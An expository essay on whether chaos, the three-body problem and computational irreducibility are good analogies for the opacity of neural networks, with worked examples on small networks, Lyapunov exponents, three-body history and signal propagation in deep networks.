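# Chaos, the three-body problem and computational irreducibility as analogies for the opacity of neural networks

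## Neural networks, opacity, and the difference between predicting and explaining

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many copies of one simple operation, which multiplies some numbers by fixed factors, adds the results, and passes the sum through a curve or a cut-off. Such networks label photographs, translate between languages and produce the text of chatbots. A training procedure sets the factors through many small corrections that reduce the network's errors on examples. Engineers can then print every factor and repeat every multiplication, but for a large network they can only partly explain why it gives the answers it does. Researchers call this opacity. People often try to explain it by comparing networks with chaotic systems, such as three bodies moving under one another's gravity, or with computations that have no shortcut to their result.

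Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that people who study neural networks are in an odd position by the standards of other sciences. (Mechanistic interpretability explains a network's behaviour by finding the parts and steps inside it that cause it.) Biologists have imperfect instruments and specimens that differ from one another, whereas someone who studies a network can measure it exactly, repeat any experiment perfectly, and change any number at any point in the computation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi liken this to a physicist who could measure and move every atom at will. Yet knowing every part completely is not enough to understand the network as a whole.

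### A network small enough to work by hand

Craven and Shavlik (1997), in *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining*, use a single unit as an illustration. It receives five inputs, x1 to x5, each of them 0 or 1. It multiplies them by 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4, adds the constant −9, and outputs 1 if the total is above zero and 0 otherwise. Two more units turn their example into a network with two layers:

| Unit | Inputs | Weights | Constant |
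|---|---|---|---|
| A | x1, x2, x3, x4, x5 | 6, 4, 4, 0, −4 | −9 |
| B | x1, x2, x3, x4, x5 | 0, 0, 0, 5, 5 | −7 |
| C | outputs of A and B | 3, −2 | −2 |

A weight is the factor by which a unit multiplies one of its inputs. A layer is a group of units that can compute in parallel because none depends on another's result. Here, A and B form one layer and C forms the next. A forward pass computes the output from the input, layer by layer, with fixed weights. This is a feedforward network because signals run from input to output once, without loops.

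Suppose every input is 1 except x4. Unit A computes 6 + 4 + 4 − 4 − 9 = 1, which is above zero, so it outputs 1. Unit B computes 5 − 7 = −2 and outputs 0. Unit C then computes 3 − 2 = 1, and the network's answer is 1. The pass takes twelve multiplications, twelve additions and three comparisons.

This network can also be explained. Unit A outputs 1 exactly when x1 is 1 and at least two of these conditions hold: x2 is 1, x3 is 1, x5 is 0. Unit B outputs 1 only when x4 and x5 are both 1. Unit C repeats A's output unless B outputs 1, in which case C outputs 0. These rules replace fifteen numbers and make it easy to see which changes would alter the network's output.

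Larger networks are harder to explain this way, for reasons Craven and Shavlik gave in the 1990s. One is the number of weights. Their typical network had hundreds or thousands, while AlexNet, a well-known network for labelling photographs, has over 60 million, as Aaron Bornstein noted in Nautilus in 2016. Another is that inputs interact. In the network above, x4 makes no difference when x5 is 0 but can reverse the answer when x5 is 1, so nobody can say what x4 does without knowing x5. The units in the middle also seldom have meanings as clear as B's, because a concept usually corresponds to a pattern across many units, and each unit takes part in many patterns.

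### Loops, generated text and training

A recurrent network applies the same update repeatedly to its own state. The example network becomes recurrent if we connect C's output to x4, so that each pass supplies an input to the next, and hold the other four inputs at 1. If x4 starts at 0, the output alternates between 1 and 0 forever, starting with 1. The weights are the same as before, but the network's state now changes from step to step, so we can ask what it will be after a million steps. That question has no meaning for a single pass.

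A language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, also runs in a loop, extending a text by one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Each forward pass takes the text so far and computes a probability for every possible next token. A separate step then picks either the most probable token or a random one weighted by the probabilities, and appends it to the text. The next pass starts from this longer text, which includes the chosen token but not the probabilities of the alternatives.

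Training changes the weights. The procedure measures the network's error on some examples and computes the gradient, which gives, for each weight, the rate at which the error rises as that weight increases. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. If the error rises at a rate of 0.3 as A's first weight increases, and the step size is 0.1, the weight goes from 6 to 6 − 0.1 × 0.3 = 5.97. This requires smooth curves in place of the cut-off at zero, because with a cut-off a slight change in a weight usually leaves the output unchanged, which makes the gradient zero. The procedure then repeats with the new weights. A training run is the whole sequence of weight values.

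### Two kinds of opacity

Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, distinguish two kinds of opacity that can remain even for someone who knows all of this arithmetic. Prediction opacity is not knowing why a trained network gives its outputs or, in their terms, which patterns in the world its function encodes. Learning opacity is not understanding how training produced the network. They count as learning opacity puzzles about the exact path of the weights and about broader events such as grokking, in which a network's performance on unfamiliar examples improves abruptly, long after it has mastered its training data.

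Access to a network doesn't remove either kind of opacity. Its designers can record every step of training and still find grokking mysterious, which is why Stein and Raidl look for the source of learning opacity in the dynamics of training. They expect progress there to also help with prediction opacity, since training produces the function. That is plausible, but one kind of opacity can remain when the other is gone. A researcher might work out exactly which rule a network follows without knowing why training arrived at that rule instead of another that fits the examples equally well.

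### Running, foretelling and explaining

The word "prediction" has two easily confused senses here. When machine-learning researchers say that a network predicts, they mean that its output is a guess about the world, such as that a patient will develop complications. Comparisons with chaos and irreducible computation concern somebody's prediction of what the network will output. "Foretelling" is a safer word for this second sense. Running a network means computing its output by carrying out the forward pass. Foretelling the output means saying what it will be without running the network, and explaining it means saying why it came out as it did.

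Each of these abilities can occur without the other two. A taxpayer who works through a long form line by line can calculate the tax due without being able to predict it beforehand or explain why line 14 subtracts what it does. An angler who has noticed that high water comes about fifty minutes later each day can predict tomorrow's tide without knowing the moon's role in it. A mechanic who pulls a nail out of a flat tyre can explain the puncture without driving the route again, even though nobody could have predicted it that morning.

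The small network also shows the difference between predicting and explaining. It has only 32 possible inputs, so a person could run it on all of them and list the outputs, of which 7 are 1 and 25 are 0. Anyone with the list could then predict every output by looking it up, but the list doesn't explain why the network produces those outputs.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define an explanation as an answer to a "why" question and connect understanding with compression. On their account, a good explanation is shorter than the observations it covers, and a person can use it to recover those observations and anticipate new ones. Being shorter is not enough, since a zip file is shorter than the original document but does not help anyone understand it.

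They also borrow vision scientist David Marr's 1982 scheme for describing any machine that processes information at three levels. The implementation level covers the physical operations, the algorithmic level covers the procedure and what its internal quantities represent, and the computational level covers the goal and why the procedure suits it. For the small network, the table of weights belongs to the implementation level, and the rule about x1 and "at least two of" belongs to the algorithmic level. The computational level can't be described until somebody says what the five inputs stand for. With a large network, people know essentially everything at the implementation level but have difficulty describing the other two.

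A hospital case that Bornstein retells shows why the difference between predicting and explaining can matter. A team at the University of Pittsburgh Medical Center compared several methods for judging which pneumonia patients were at low risk and could go home. Neural networks were the most accurate. Another method produced rules that people could read, and one of those rules was to send home patients who also had asthma, a group in serious danger from pneumonia. The rule reflected a real pattern in the records. The hospital had always put such patients in intensive care, where they did so well that asthma looked protective. Rich Caruana and colleagues, who reported the episode, had no doubt that the networks had learned the same pattern. Doctors could get a prediction from the networks for any patient, but they couldn't tell from the networks' high accuracy what the predictions were based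 on.

### The complaint in the 1990s

Critics have objected for decades that a network shows what it recognises but not why. Minsky (1990), in *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy*, called this the "Problem of Opacity" and ranked it as the most serious limitation of networks: the knowledge in a network's numerical coefficients is not accessible outside that network. Minsky suspected that brains had never solved the problem either, and that their parts rely on rough models of one another. By 1996 a University of Cambridge examination question in *Computational Neuroscience* listed among the issues for students "the ability to explain why a given output value is justified". Tickle, Golea and colleagues (1997), in *The truth is in there*, divided this missing ability into explaining how a network reaches a particular decision and setting out everything it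 has learned.

One response was rule extraction, which Andrews, Diederich and Tickle (1995) reviewed in *Survey and critique of techniques for extracting rules from trained artificial neural networks* when the research was a few years old. Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, defined the task as using a trained network and its training data to produce a description that people can follow and that closely approximates the network's behaviour. Craven treated accuracy and comprehensibility as separate criteria because the method that scores best on one often does not score best on the other.

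For a unit like A, three if-then rules solve the task exactly. Beyond such cases, the task quickly became hard. Thrun (1995), in *Extracting Rules from Artificial Neural Networks with Distributed Representations*, trained a small network to compute the position of the tip of a five-jointed robot arm from the angles of its joints. The arm stood on a table, and an arrangement of the joints was safe if the tip was not below the table's surface. Thrun's method could prove rules of the form "if these angles lie within these limits, the position is safe". It did this by assuming that some angles within the limits gave an unsafe output, and then showing that no possible set of values inside the network was consistent with that assumption. One rule involved only two joints and covered 17.1% of all arrangements. But the first 10 rules together covered 30.2%, the first 1,000 covered 61.6%, and 10,000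 still covered only 84.4%. Thrun concluded that "neural networks are their own best description". Each rule describes a straight-sided box, and a finite number of these can't completely fill the safe region because its border is curved.

The experiment does not fully support that conclusion. Ten thousand rules failed to cover the network's behaviour, but the behaviour can be summarised in one sentence: the position is safe if the tip stays above the table. If-then rules about separate joint angles were poorly suited to describing this geometric condition. The summary does not explain how the network's five middle units approximate the geometry, so it is an explanation only at Marr's computational level. Still, the failure of one kind of description is weak evidence that no other kind will work.

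An algorithm named TREPAN had the opposite result, predicting a network's outputs well but explaining little. In *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (1995), Craven and Shavlik used it to run a network on invented cases and build a decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no tests, that reproduced the outputs. On four tasks, including diagnosing heart disease and classifying members of the US Congress by their votes, trees with about 9 to 12 tests matched the networks' outputs on 86% to 96% of new cases. A person could use such a tree to predict most of the network's outputs with pencil and paper. But TREPAN used only the network's outputs, and Craven and Shavlik remarked that it would work just as well on other kinds of opaque systems. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish an account that yields the same outputs as a network from one whose steps match the steps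 inside it, and a TREPAN tree is the first kind. Rule extraction methods like TREPAN never became standard practice, and Craven and Shavlik conceded in *Rule Extraction* (1999) that after nearly a decade rule extraction had not had the impact it should have.

### Two analogies and four things to compare

The comparisons with physics and computation suggest that the difficulty might have a deeper cause than a poor choice of language. According to the analogy with chaos, a network is hard to understand for the same reason that the motion of three gravitating bodies is hard to predict: tiny initial differences grow until they dominate the outcome. According to the analogy with computational irreducibility, a network is hard to understand because nobody can find its outcome with substantially less work than running the computation. Taken literally, both are claims about prediction, while Minsky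 and the rule extractors complained about explanation. Arguing from one to the other requires a further premise, that people cannot explain what they cannot predict. The example of the mechanic and the nail is a reason to doubt that premise as a general rule.

Each analogy also has to be about something definite, and "the network" can mean any of four things:

- a single forward pass, which stops after a fixed number of layers;
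- a recurrent or feedback loop, which can go on for as long as anyone lets it;
- a text that a model generates, where every turn of the loop goes through the choice of one token from a finite list;
- a training run, in which the weights change from step to step.

The answer depends on the analogy. Chaos, for instance, concerns motion that continues indefinitely, but a forward pass through the small network ends after two layers.

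## Chaos and the three-body problem

A dynamical system has a set of possible states and a fixed rule that turns each state into the next or, where time runs continuously, sets how fast the state changes. For a swinging pendulum, the state is its angle and velocity. The same state always leads to the same future, even in a chaotic system, but there a tiny difference between two states typically grows much faster than it would in a pendulum.

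### A chaotic rule in one line

The biologist Robert May popularised the logistic map in 1976 as a model of how an animal population changes from one generation to the next. The next value is r × x × (1 − x), where x is the present population on a scale from 0 to 1 and r is a growth rate. Stein and Raidl set r to 4 and start the map from 0.51 and from 0.52. After ten steps the first start gives about 0.530 and the second about 0.996. Working out the steps in between shows how the two part company:

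| Step | From 0.51 | From 0.52 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5100 | 0.5200 | 0.0100 |
| 1 | 0.9996 | 0.9984 | 0.0012 |
| 2 | 0.0016 | 0.0064 | 0.0048 |
| 3 | 0.0064 | 0.0254 | 0.0190 |
| 4 | 0.0254 | 0.0990 | 0.0736 |
| 5 | 0.0990 | 0.3568 | 0.2578 |
| 6 | 0.3567 | 0.9180 | 0.5613 |
| 10 | 0.5305 | 0.9958 | 0.4653 |

The gap shrinks at first because each step multiplies a small difference by the slope of the rule's graph, 4 − 8x (ignoring the sign), which is close to 0 near x = 0.5. Near 0 and 1 the slope is close to 4, so the gap then roughly quadruples for several steps. By step 6 it covers more than half the interval. It can't keep growing, because both values stay between 0 and 1. From then on it rises and falls, and its size no longer reflects the initial 0.01. This growth of small initial differences into large ones is called sensitive dependence.

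The Lyapunov exponent, written λ, is the average rate of growth. For a rule f with slope f′ and a trajectory x₀, x₁, x₂ and so on, the definition is

λ = the limit, as n → ∞, of (1/n) × [ln |f′(x₀)| + ln |f′(x₁)| + … + ln |f′(xₙ₋₁)|]

The logarithms turn repeated multiplication into addition, and the limit extends the average over unlimited time. For continuous motion, the exponent is the limit of (1/t) × ln[d(t)/d(0)] as t grows without bound, where d(t) is the distance at time t between two trajectories that start an infinitely small distance d(0) apart. A system whose state is made up of several numbers has several exponents, and people usually quote the largest. Its inverse, 1/λ, is the Lyapunov time, in which a small error grows by a factor of about 2.7.

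Knill (2005), in *Lyapunov Exponent*, proves that the logistic map at r = 4 has a Lyapunov exponent of ln 2, or about 0.693, for almost every starting point. The proof relabels the points of the interval so that the map's curved graph becomes a tent with straight sides of slope 2 and −2. On the tent, every small difference doubles at each step, and the relabelling doesn't change the long-run average growth rate. An error of 10⁻¹⁰ therefore fills the interval after about 33 steps, since 2³³ × 10⁻¹⁰ is about 0.86. Knill's own example, an error of 10⁻¹⁶, takes 53 steps, so measuring the starting point a million times more accurately adds only 20 steps of useful prediction.

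Chaos requires motion that stays within bounds as well as a positive Lyapunov exponent. Robert Bishop's *Chaos* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the example of a rule that multiplies a number by 1.1 at every step. If the number starts at 0.5, its values never repeat and any error grows exponentially, but the values keep getting bigger. To keep trajectories within bounds, a chaotic rule must fold them back as well as stretch them apart. The logistic map at r = 4 does both, stretching the interval from 0 to 1 to twice its length and folding it back onto itself.

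Chaos is bounded, deterministic motion that never repeats and shows sensitive dependence on initial conditions. The usual test for it is a positive Lyapunov exponent. Bishop warns that specialists have not agreed on a precise definition and that every candidate has counterexamples. Scientists tend to prefer the exponent, while many mathematicians prefer Robert Devaney's definition, which does not use it.

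The Lyapunov exponent describes infinitely small differences over infinitely long times, whereas real errors have a definite size and real forecasts end, as Bishop points out in *Global Lyapunov Exponent*, a supplement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Over a limited time, errors may grow faster or slower than the exponent suggests, or even shrink, as in the first row of the table. This report therefore uses a separate term, finite amplification, for growth over a fixed number of steps, after which the computation ends. A system can have a lot of finite amplification without being chaotic. For similar reasons, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry calls it a myth that chaotic systems are unpredictable, since they can be predicted for a while, as the weather can.

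### Three bodies and the search for a solution

The three-body problem is to work out how three masses move under one another's gravity. Newton's law gives the acceleration of each. In units that make the gravitational constant 1, the acceleration of the first body is

a₁ = m₂(r₂ − r₁)/|r₂ − r₁|³ + m₃(r₃ − r₁)/|r₃ − r₁|³

where m stands for a mass and r for a position. Each term is a pull towards one of the other bodies, proportional to that body's mass and to the inverse square of its distance (the cube is there because the top of the fraction also contains the distance). Two more lines of the same form complete the law.

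Two bodies trace ellipses, parabolas or hyperbolas around each other. Mathematicians found special solutions for three bodies early on. Chenciner (2007), in *Three body problem*, credits Leonhard Euler with motions in which the bodies stay on a line and Joseph-Louis Lagrange with motions in which they always form an equilateral triangle. Asteroids known as the Greeks and Trojans gather near the points that form such a triangle with the Sun and Jupiter. But nobody had a solution for arbitrary starting positions and speeds.

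In 1885 a competition to honour King Oscar II of Sweden and Norway invited entries on the problem for any number of bodies. According to Cesco, in *Sundman's series and related problems*, it asked for a power series, an infinite sum of rising powers, that would give the bodies' positions at all times. Henri Poincaré won with a memoir that instead studied the overall pattern of possible motions. Barrow-Green (1993), in *Poincare and the Three Body Problem*, compared the winning version with the one printed in 1890 and found that they differed drastically. Poincaré had discovered a serious error after the award, and he came upon chaotic motion only while correcting it. He had thought he had proved stability for a simplified case in which one body is too light to affect the other two. The error concerned two families of motions, those that approach a repeating orbit in the distant future and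 those that left it in the distant past. When these families cross, they cross infinitely often, and nearby motions become extremely complicated.

Karl Sundman, an astronomer in Helsinki, found the power series in work he brought together in 1912. A series in ordinary time breaks down when two bodies collide, because their speeds become infinite. Sundman replaced time with a variable in which the motion slows as two bodies approach, which let him continue the motion through the collision. He proved that all three bodies can collide at once only if the system's total angular momentum, a measure of its rotation, is zero. When it is not zero, he mapped all of time to a variable between −1 and 1 and showed that a power series in this variable converges throughout that interval. Barrow-Green remarks that his methods were simple and used only classical results about differential equations.

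This settled the problem as the competition had posed it, but it was of almost no use. The mathematician George Birkhoff admired the achievement but called the series "valueless" for calculation. Using older calculations by Belorizky, Yip estimates in notes for a student project that more than 10 to the power 8,000,000 terms would be needed. The series also does not show what the orbits look like, and Chenciner writes that it gives no insight into the nature of the solutions.

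In practice, astronomers use numerical integration, in which a computer calculates the gravitational pulls between the bodies, moves the bodies a tiny step and repeats. Rounding at each step displaces the bodies slightly, and chaos amplifies these displacements just as it amplifies measurement errors. A program called Brutus limits these errors by repeating the whole calculation with finer steps and more digits until the answer stops changing. Anyone who has the exact starting positions can therefore follow the motion for as long as their computing resources allow, adding roughly one decimal digit of precision for every 2.3 Lyapunov times.

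### "No simple formula" is a different claim from "chaotic"

Chaos and the lack of an exact formula are separate properties, though people often confuse them. The logistic map at r = 4 is chaotic, yet an exact formula gives its state after any number of steps. A single planet circling a star moves regularly, but its position at a given time has no formula in elementary functions. Astronomers calculate the position by successive approximation, and an error in the starting conditions grows only in proportion to the time elapsed.

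Mathematicians have also proved less about missing formulas for three bodies than the popular phrase suggests. The proofs concern conserved quantities such as energy, which simplify a problem and, when there are enough of them, solve it. Heinrich Bruns showed that three bodies have no conserved quantities beyond the known ones that are algebraic in the positions and momenta. Chenciner says the proofs in this area rely on somewhat restrictive notions of what counts as a solution. The proofs also don't rule out regular motion. In 1961 Vladimir Arnold proved that, if planets are light enough compared with their star, a definite share of their possible motions stays regular forever.

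Even three bodies of similar mass sometimes behave regularly in simulations. In *Isles of regularity in a sea of chaos*, Trani, Leigh and colleagues (2024) simulated a million encounters in which a third body falls towards a pair that orbit each other. The masses were 12.5, 15 and 17.5 times the Sun's, and only two angles varied between starts. Chaos arises while all three bodies weave around each other at close quarters. These periods alternate with others in which two bodies form a temporary pair while the third swings out and falls back, until one body escapes for good. Trani and colleagues called a start regular if the same body escaped in more than two thirds of its nearest neighbours. By this test, 37% of starts were regular, and the share ranged from 28% to 84% across other arrangements. Most regular encounters ended after a single close approach, too soon for chaos to develop.

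The chaotic regions, however, are as unpredictable as their reputation suggests. Trani and colleagues magnified one until neighbouring starting points differed by 1/320 of the Planck length, far less than physicists can measure, and which body escaped still varied between neighbours.

### Predicting the crowd when nobody can predict the case

Chaos can make statistical prediction easier. Stone and Leigh (2019), in *A Statistical Solution to the Chaotic, Non-Hierarchical Three-Body Problem*, assumed that close encounters between the bodies erase all information about their starting conditions except the conserved quantities, chiefly energy and angular momentum. Every arrangement that these quantities permit when the trio breaks up is then equally likely. From this they derived formulas for how often the surviving pair will have a given energy, tilt or eccentricity (how stretched its orbit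 is, from 0 for a circle to nearly 1 for a long, thin ellipse).

For systems with a lot of angular momentum, the probability density for eccentricity e is predicted to be (6/5) × e × (1 + e). About 22% of surviving pairs should therefore have eccentricities above 0.9, compared with 19% on the usual earlier assumption. Stone and Leigh explain that a very stretched orbit reaches about twice as far out as a circular one of the same energy, which leaves more room for a break-up to produce it. This explains a pattern in the outcomes, even though nobody can predict the outcome of a particular encounter.

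They tested the formulas against three sets of roughly 100,000 simulated encounters and found good agreement for those that went through repeated chaotic interactions. About half of the encounters did not become chaotic and ended abruptly. When applied to all encounters in later simulations by Trani and colleagues, the theory gave the lightest, middle and heaviest bodies chances of 64%, 25% and 11% of being the one to escape, while the simulated figures were 43%, 30% and 27%. With the starting conditions that led to regular motion excluded, the sizes and eccentricities of the surviving orbits broadly matched the theory. The theory thus works for chaotic motion but not for regular motion, which shows that chaos does not prevent us from knowing useful things about a system.

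### A network that learned the three-body problem

In *Newton vs the machine*, Breen, Foley and colleagues (2019) used a feedforward neural network to predict the motion of three equal masses that start at rest in a plane. They computed 10,000 such motions with Brutus, trained the network on 9,900 of them and kept the other 100 to check it. The network receives a time and the starting position of one body and gives the positions of two bodies at that time, from which the third follows by symmetry. A forward pass took about a thousandth of a second whatever the time requested, on average some 100,000 times faster than Brutus and in some cases 100 million times faster. In their examples, the average error was at most a tenth of the initial distance from the centre to the farthest body.

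Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis objected to the scope of this result in Nautilus' *Are Neural Networks About to Reinvent Physics?* (2019). The starting conditions are specified by two numbers in the restricted case and ten in the general problem. Ten thousand examples cover a two-dimensional space as densely as a 100-by-100 grid, so the network only has to interpolate between nearby cases that a conventional program has already solved. In ten dimensions, the same number of examples would give between two and three along each dimension. Marcus and Davis also reported that Jonathan Goodman, a mathematician at New York University, considered modern conventional methods much faster than the timings in the comparison. They argued, too, that no algorithm can predict a chaotic system over the long term.

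The criticism of scope is sound, and Breen and colleagues listed unequal masses and less symmetrical starts as future work. The point about the long term is true but does not apply to their result, because their best network covered only 3.9 units of time. A unit is roughly how long a body takes to cross the system. From pairs of nearby starts, they estimated a typical Lyapunov exponent of 1.30 per unit. The window therefore lasted about five Lyapunov times, over which a small error grows roughly 160-fold. An error of a millionth in the starting position would grow to less than two ten-thousandths by the end. Networks they trained on longer windows did worse. The result is good evidence that a fixed computation can imitate chaotic motion for a limited time, but not that it can do so indefinitely.

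### The analogy, premise by premise

People usually make the comparison between three bodies and neural networks in a sentence, but it has the form of an argument:

1. Physicists know the law that governs three bodies.
2. They still can't foretell what the bodies will do.
3. Engineers likewise know every weight in a neural network.
4. So the opacity of a network is of the same kind as the unpredictability of three bodies.

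The first premise is true in a strong sense, because physicists have the law written down and understand it. They can say what each symbol stands for and what would change if one of the masses doubled.

The second is true only of chaotic starts over long times. Regular starts are predictable, and so are chaotic ones for a few Lyapunov times. Where prediction does fail, it fails because the starting state isn't measured exactly enough. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, works this out for an idealised pinball machine where a ball bounces between three round posts of radius 2 cm, set 5 cm apart. Each bounce multiplies an error in the ball's position by at least five. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom has grown to 2.4 cm, more than the radius of a post. School geometry is enough to follow the ball, so understanding the rules better wouldn't help a player,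 who would need to know the starting position more exactly than physics allows.

The word "know" has a different meaning in the third premise. Engineers can read every weight in a network, but they do not understand the enormous rule those weights make up as a physicist understands Newton's short law. The starting states differ too. The state of three bodies is measured imprecisely, whereas a network's input is a string of digits that anyone can copy exactly.

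The conclusion therefore does not follow. A better telescope would let an astronomer predict the motion of three bodies for longer, but more precise data would not help a researcher who wants to know why a network labelled a photograph "wolf", because she already has the exact value of every pixel. She can also run the network as often as she likes to get its answer. She lacks an account of how the weights produce that answer, whereas astronomers have had the equivalent account of three bodies since Newton published his laws of motion and gravitation.

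Another difference, according to Stein and Raidl, is that chaos makes it hard for scientists to confirm that they have the right law for a natural system. Normally, if a model is right, better measurements of the system's starting state should bring the predictions steadily closer to what happens. In a chaotic system, a slightly better measurement can produce a worse prediction, so a failed forecast might be due to the model or the data. Engineers don't face this problem with a neural network, because the program they study is the system itself, not a model of it.

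The analogy is even weaker when put in terms of missing formulas, because a forward pass is itself a formula, though a very long one. The network that Breen and colleagues trained has roughly 150,000 weights, going by their description of its layers, yet it covers only a small part of what Newton's law covers in three lines. Someone who had only the weights could quickly predict many three-body motions and still not know that the bodies attract one another. This lack of understanding is opacity, and it would be just as great if the network had learned the orderly motion of two bodies.

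A defender could reply that the comparison means only that complete knowledge of the parts can leave the whole obscure. That is true, and the history of the three-body problem supports it well, but the best examples don't involve chaos. In one solution to Newton's equations, three equal masses follow one another around a figure eight. The equations had implied this orbit since the seventeenth century, yet nobody knew of it until Cristopher Moore found it by computer in 1993, and it took until 2000 for Chenciner and Richard Montgomery to prove that it exists. The orbit is stable and repeats exactly, so the growth of small errors doesn't explain why it went undiscovered for so long.

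Sundman's series is an even closer parallel to a printout of a network's weights, because it is exact and covers nearly every case, yet almost nobody can learn anything from it. More helpful descriptions came from people who found better quantities to describe, such as Poincaré's families of orbits, or the energy and angular momentum from which Stone and Leigh calculate the odds of different outcomes. Neither Newton's law nor a table of weights comes with a list of the quantities that would make the system it describes intelligible.

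## One pass through a feedforward network

A forward pass is like the logistic map in that each layer works on the results of the one before, and a small change in the input can become a large change in the output. The pass is a dynamical system if the layer number is treated as time. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Farid, 2026) treats the networks behind chatbots this way. The comparison yields useful measurements, but a forward pass is not chaotic in the strict sense.

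### Where the definition fails

The simplest reason is that the pass stops. Language models have between 6 and about 100 layers, as Farid notes, while the Lyapunov exponent is an average over unlimited time. The first 50 steps count for less and less in that average as more steps follow, so if we imagined a 50-layer network going on forever, its exponent would depend only on the imaginary layers.

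Another difference is that the logistic map applies the same formula at every step, whereas each layer of a network has its own weights. Layers can also differ in size, as Storm, Linander and colleagues (2023) point out in *Finite-time Lyapunov exponents of deep neural networks*. One of their networks takes in the 784 brightness values of a small picture, and its next layer has only 20 units. A list of 20 numbers can't be close to a list of 784, so it makes no sense to ask whether the motion repeats or folds back into the same region. Size matters less for language models, whose layers mostly pass on lists of equal length, but their weights still differ from layer to layer.

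Suppose a small difference grows by a factor of 1.2 at each of 50 layers. Since 1.2⁵⁰ is about 9,100, a difference of one millionth in the input becomes about 0.009 in the output, and then the computation ends. In a chaotic system, the difference would keep growing until it was as large as the system allows. Knowing the input to within a millionth is therefore enough to get this network's output right to within 0.01, but no fixed precision is enough to predict a chaotic system indefinitely far ahead.

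Researchers therefore use a finite-time Lyapunov exponent, the average growth rate over the layers that a network actually has:

Λ = (1/L) × ln σ

Here L is the number of layers, and σ is the largest factor by which the network stretches any tiny change to a given input. σ is the largest singular value of the Jacobian, the table of rates at which each output number changes with each input number. In the example, Λ is ln 1.2, or about 0.18. A positive Λ means the network amplifies some small changes, which almost any useful network does.

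A forward pass also has a limit on how much it can amplify differences between inputs. A function has a Lipschitz bound K if two outputs never differ by more than K times the difference between their inputs. Attention, the operation that lets a language model combine information from different tokens, has such a bound only while its inputs stay within a fixed range, according to *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025). Even then, the provable bound may be extremely high. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and colleagues, 2025) describes a language model with a guaranteed bound, which had to rise to 10²⁶⁴ for the model to match the accuracy of an ordinary one. This bound was calculated by combining the worst cases of all the model's parts, as if they could all occur on the same input. In practice, the largest number inside the model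 was 160 on a batch of 393,000 tokens, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary model.

### Order and chaos in random networks

The comparison to chaos is best justified for very deep networks with random weights. In *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016) studied how two similar inputs change as they pass through such a network. They drew each weight at random from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance σ_w²/N, where N is the number of units in a layer. They drew the constant added to each unit's sum from a bell curve with variance σ_b². Each unit then applies a function φ to its sum, such as tanh, an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1.

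When the layers are very wide, the randomness averages out, and two quantities are enough to follow what happens. The size of the signal, q, is the mean square of the sums in a layer. It changes from one layer to the next according to

q_next = σ_w² × E[φ(√q × z)²] + σ_b²

where E means the average over values of z drawn from a standard bell curve. With tanh, q usually settles at a fixed value q* within about four layers. The other quantity is the correlation c between the sums that the two inputs produce, which is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are unrelated. Once q has settled, c follows

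c_next = (σ_w² × E[φ(u₁) × φ(u₂)] + σ_b²) / q*

where u₁ and u₂ come from bell curves with variance q* and have correlation c with each other. If c is 1, it stays at 1, since identical inputs give identical results. For nearly identical inputs, everything depends on the slope of this rule at c = 1:

χ₁ = σ_w² × E[φ′(√q* × z)²]

On average, each layer multiplies the squared distance between two nearby inputs by χ₁, so if the distance grows by a factor of 1.2 per layer, χ₁ is 1.44. If χ₁ is below 1, the network is in what Poole and colleagues call the ordered phase, and all inputs become more and more alike. If χ₁ is above 1, the network is in the chaotic phase, and nearby inputs move apart until their correlation reaches a fixed value below 1. If φ is a straight line of slope 1 and there are no constants, χ₁ equals σ_w², so the border between the two phases is at a variance of 1. The border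 is the same for tanh without constants, because tanh is almost straight near zero.

In the chaotic phase, a circle of inputs turns into a tangled curve after several layers, and its curvature grows exponentially with depth. Poole and colleagues considered this an advantage because it lets a deep network compute functions that a shallow one could match only with vastly more units. The logarithm of χ₁ corresponds to a Lyapunov exponent, an idea that goes back to work on chaos in random recurrent networks, where the same weights act at every step. Poole and colleagues called the feedforward version "transient chaos" because a feedforward network has finite depth.

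The border matters in practice because networks are easiest to train near it. Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Information Propagation*, explained this with a depth scale ξ, the number of layers in which the correlation's distance from its final value shrinks by a factor of about 2.7. In the ordered phase, ξ is 1/(−ln χ₁), which is about 9.5 layers when χ₁ is 0.9 and about 100 when χ₁ is 0.99. At the border, ξ is infinite. Far beyond ξ, the last layer has almost no information about which inputs were similar, because all inputs look the same in the ordered phase and all pairs of inputs look equally different in the chaotic phase.

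χ₁ also governs training. To correct an early layer, the training procedure works backwards from the error at the output, and each layer multiplies the squared size of the gradient by χ₁. Over 100 layers, a χ₁ of 0.9 shrinks this squared size to about 0.00003 of its original value, so the early layers hardly learn, while a χ₁ of 1.1 makes it almost 14,000 times larger, so their weights change wildly. Schoenholz and colleagues trained networks of 10 to 300 layers to recognise handwritten digits and small photographs. Training worked up to a depth of roughly 6ξ, although they could not explain why the limit was about six. Engineers start near the "edge of chaos" because they need small differences to persist both forwards and backwards through the network, and amplification would hurt training as much as damping.

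*The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) objects that this literature uses the term "signal propagation" without defining it, and that no sensible definition would tie it to correlation. This objection weakens the theory's explanation more than its finding, since χ₁ did predict which networks would train.

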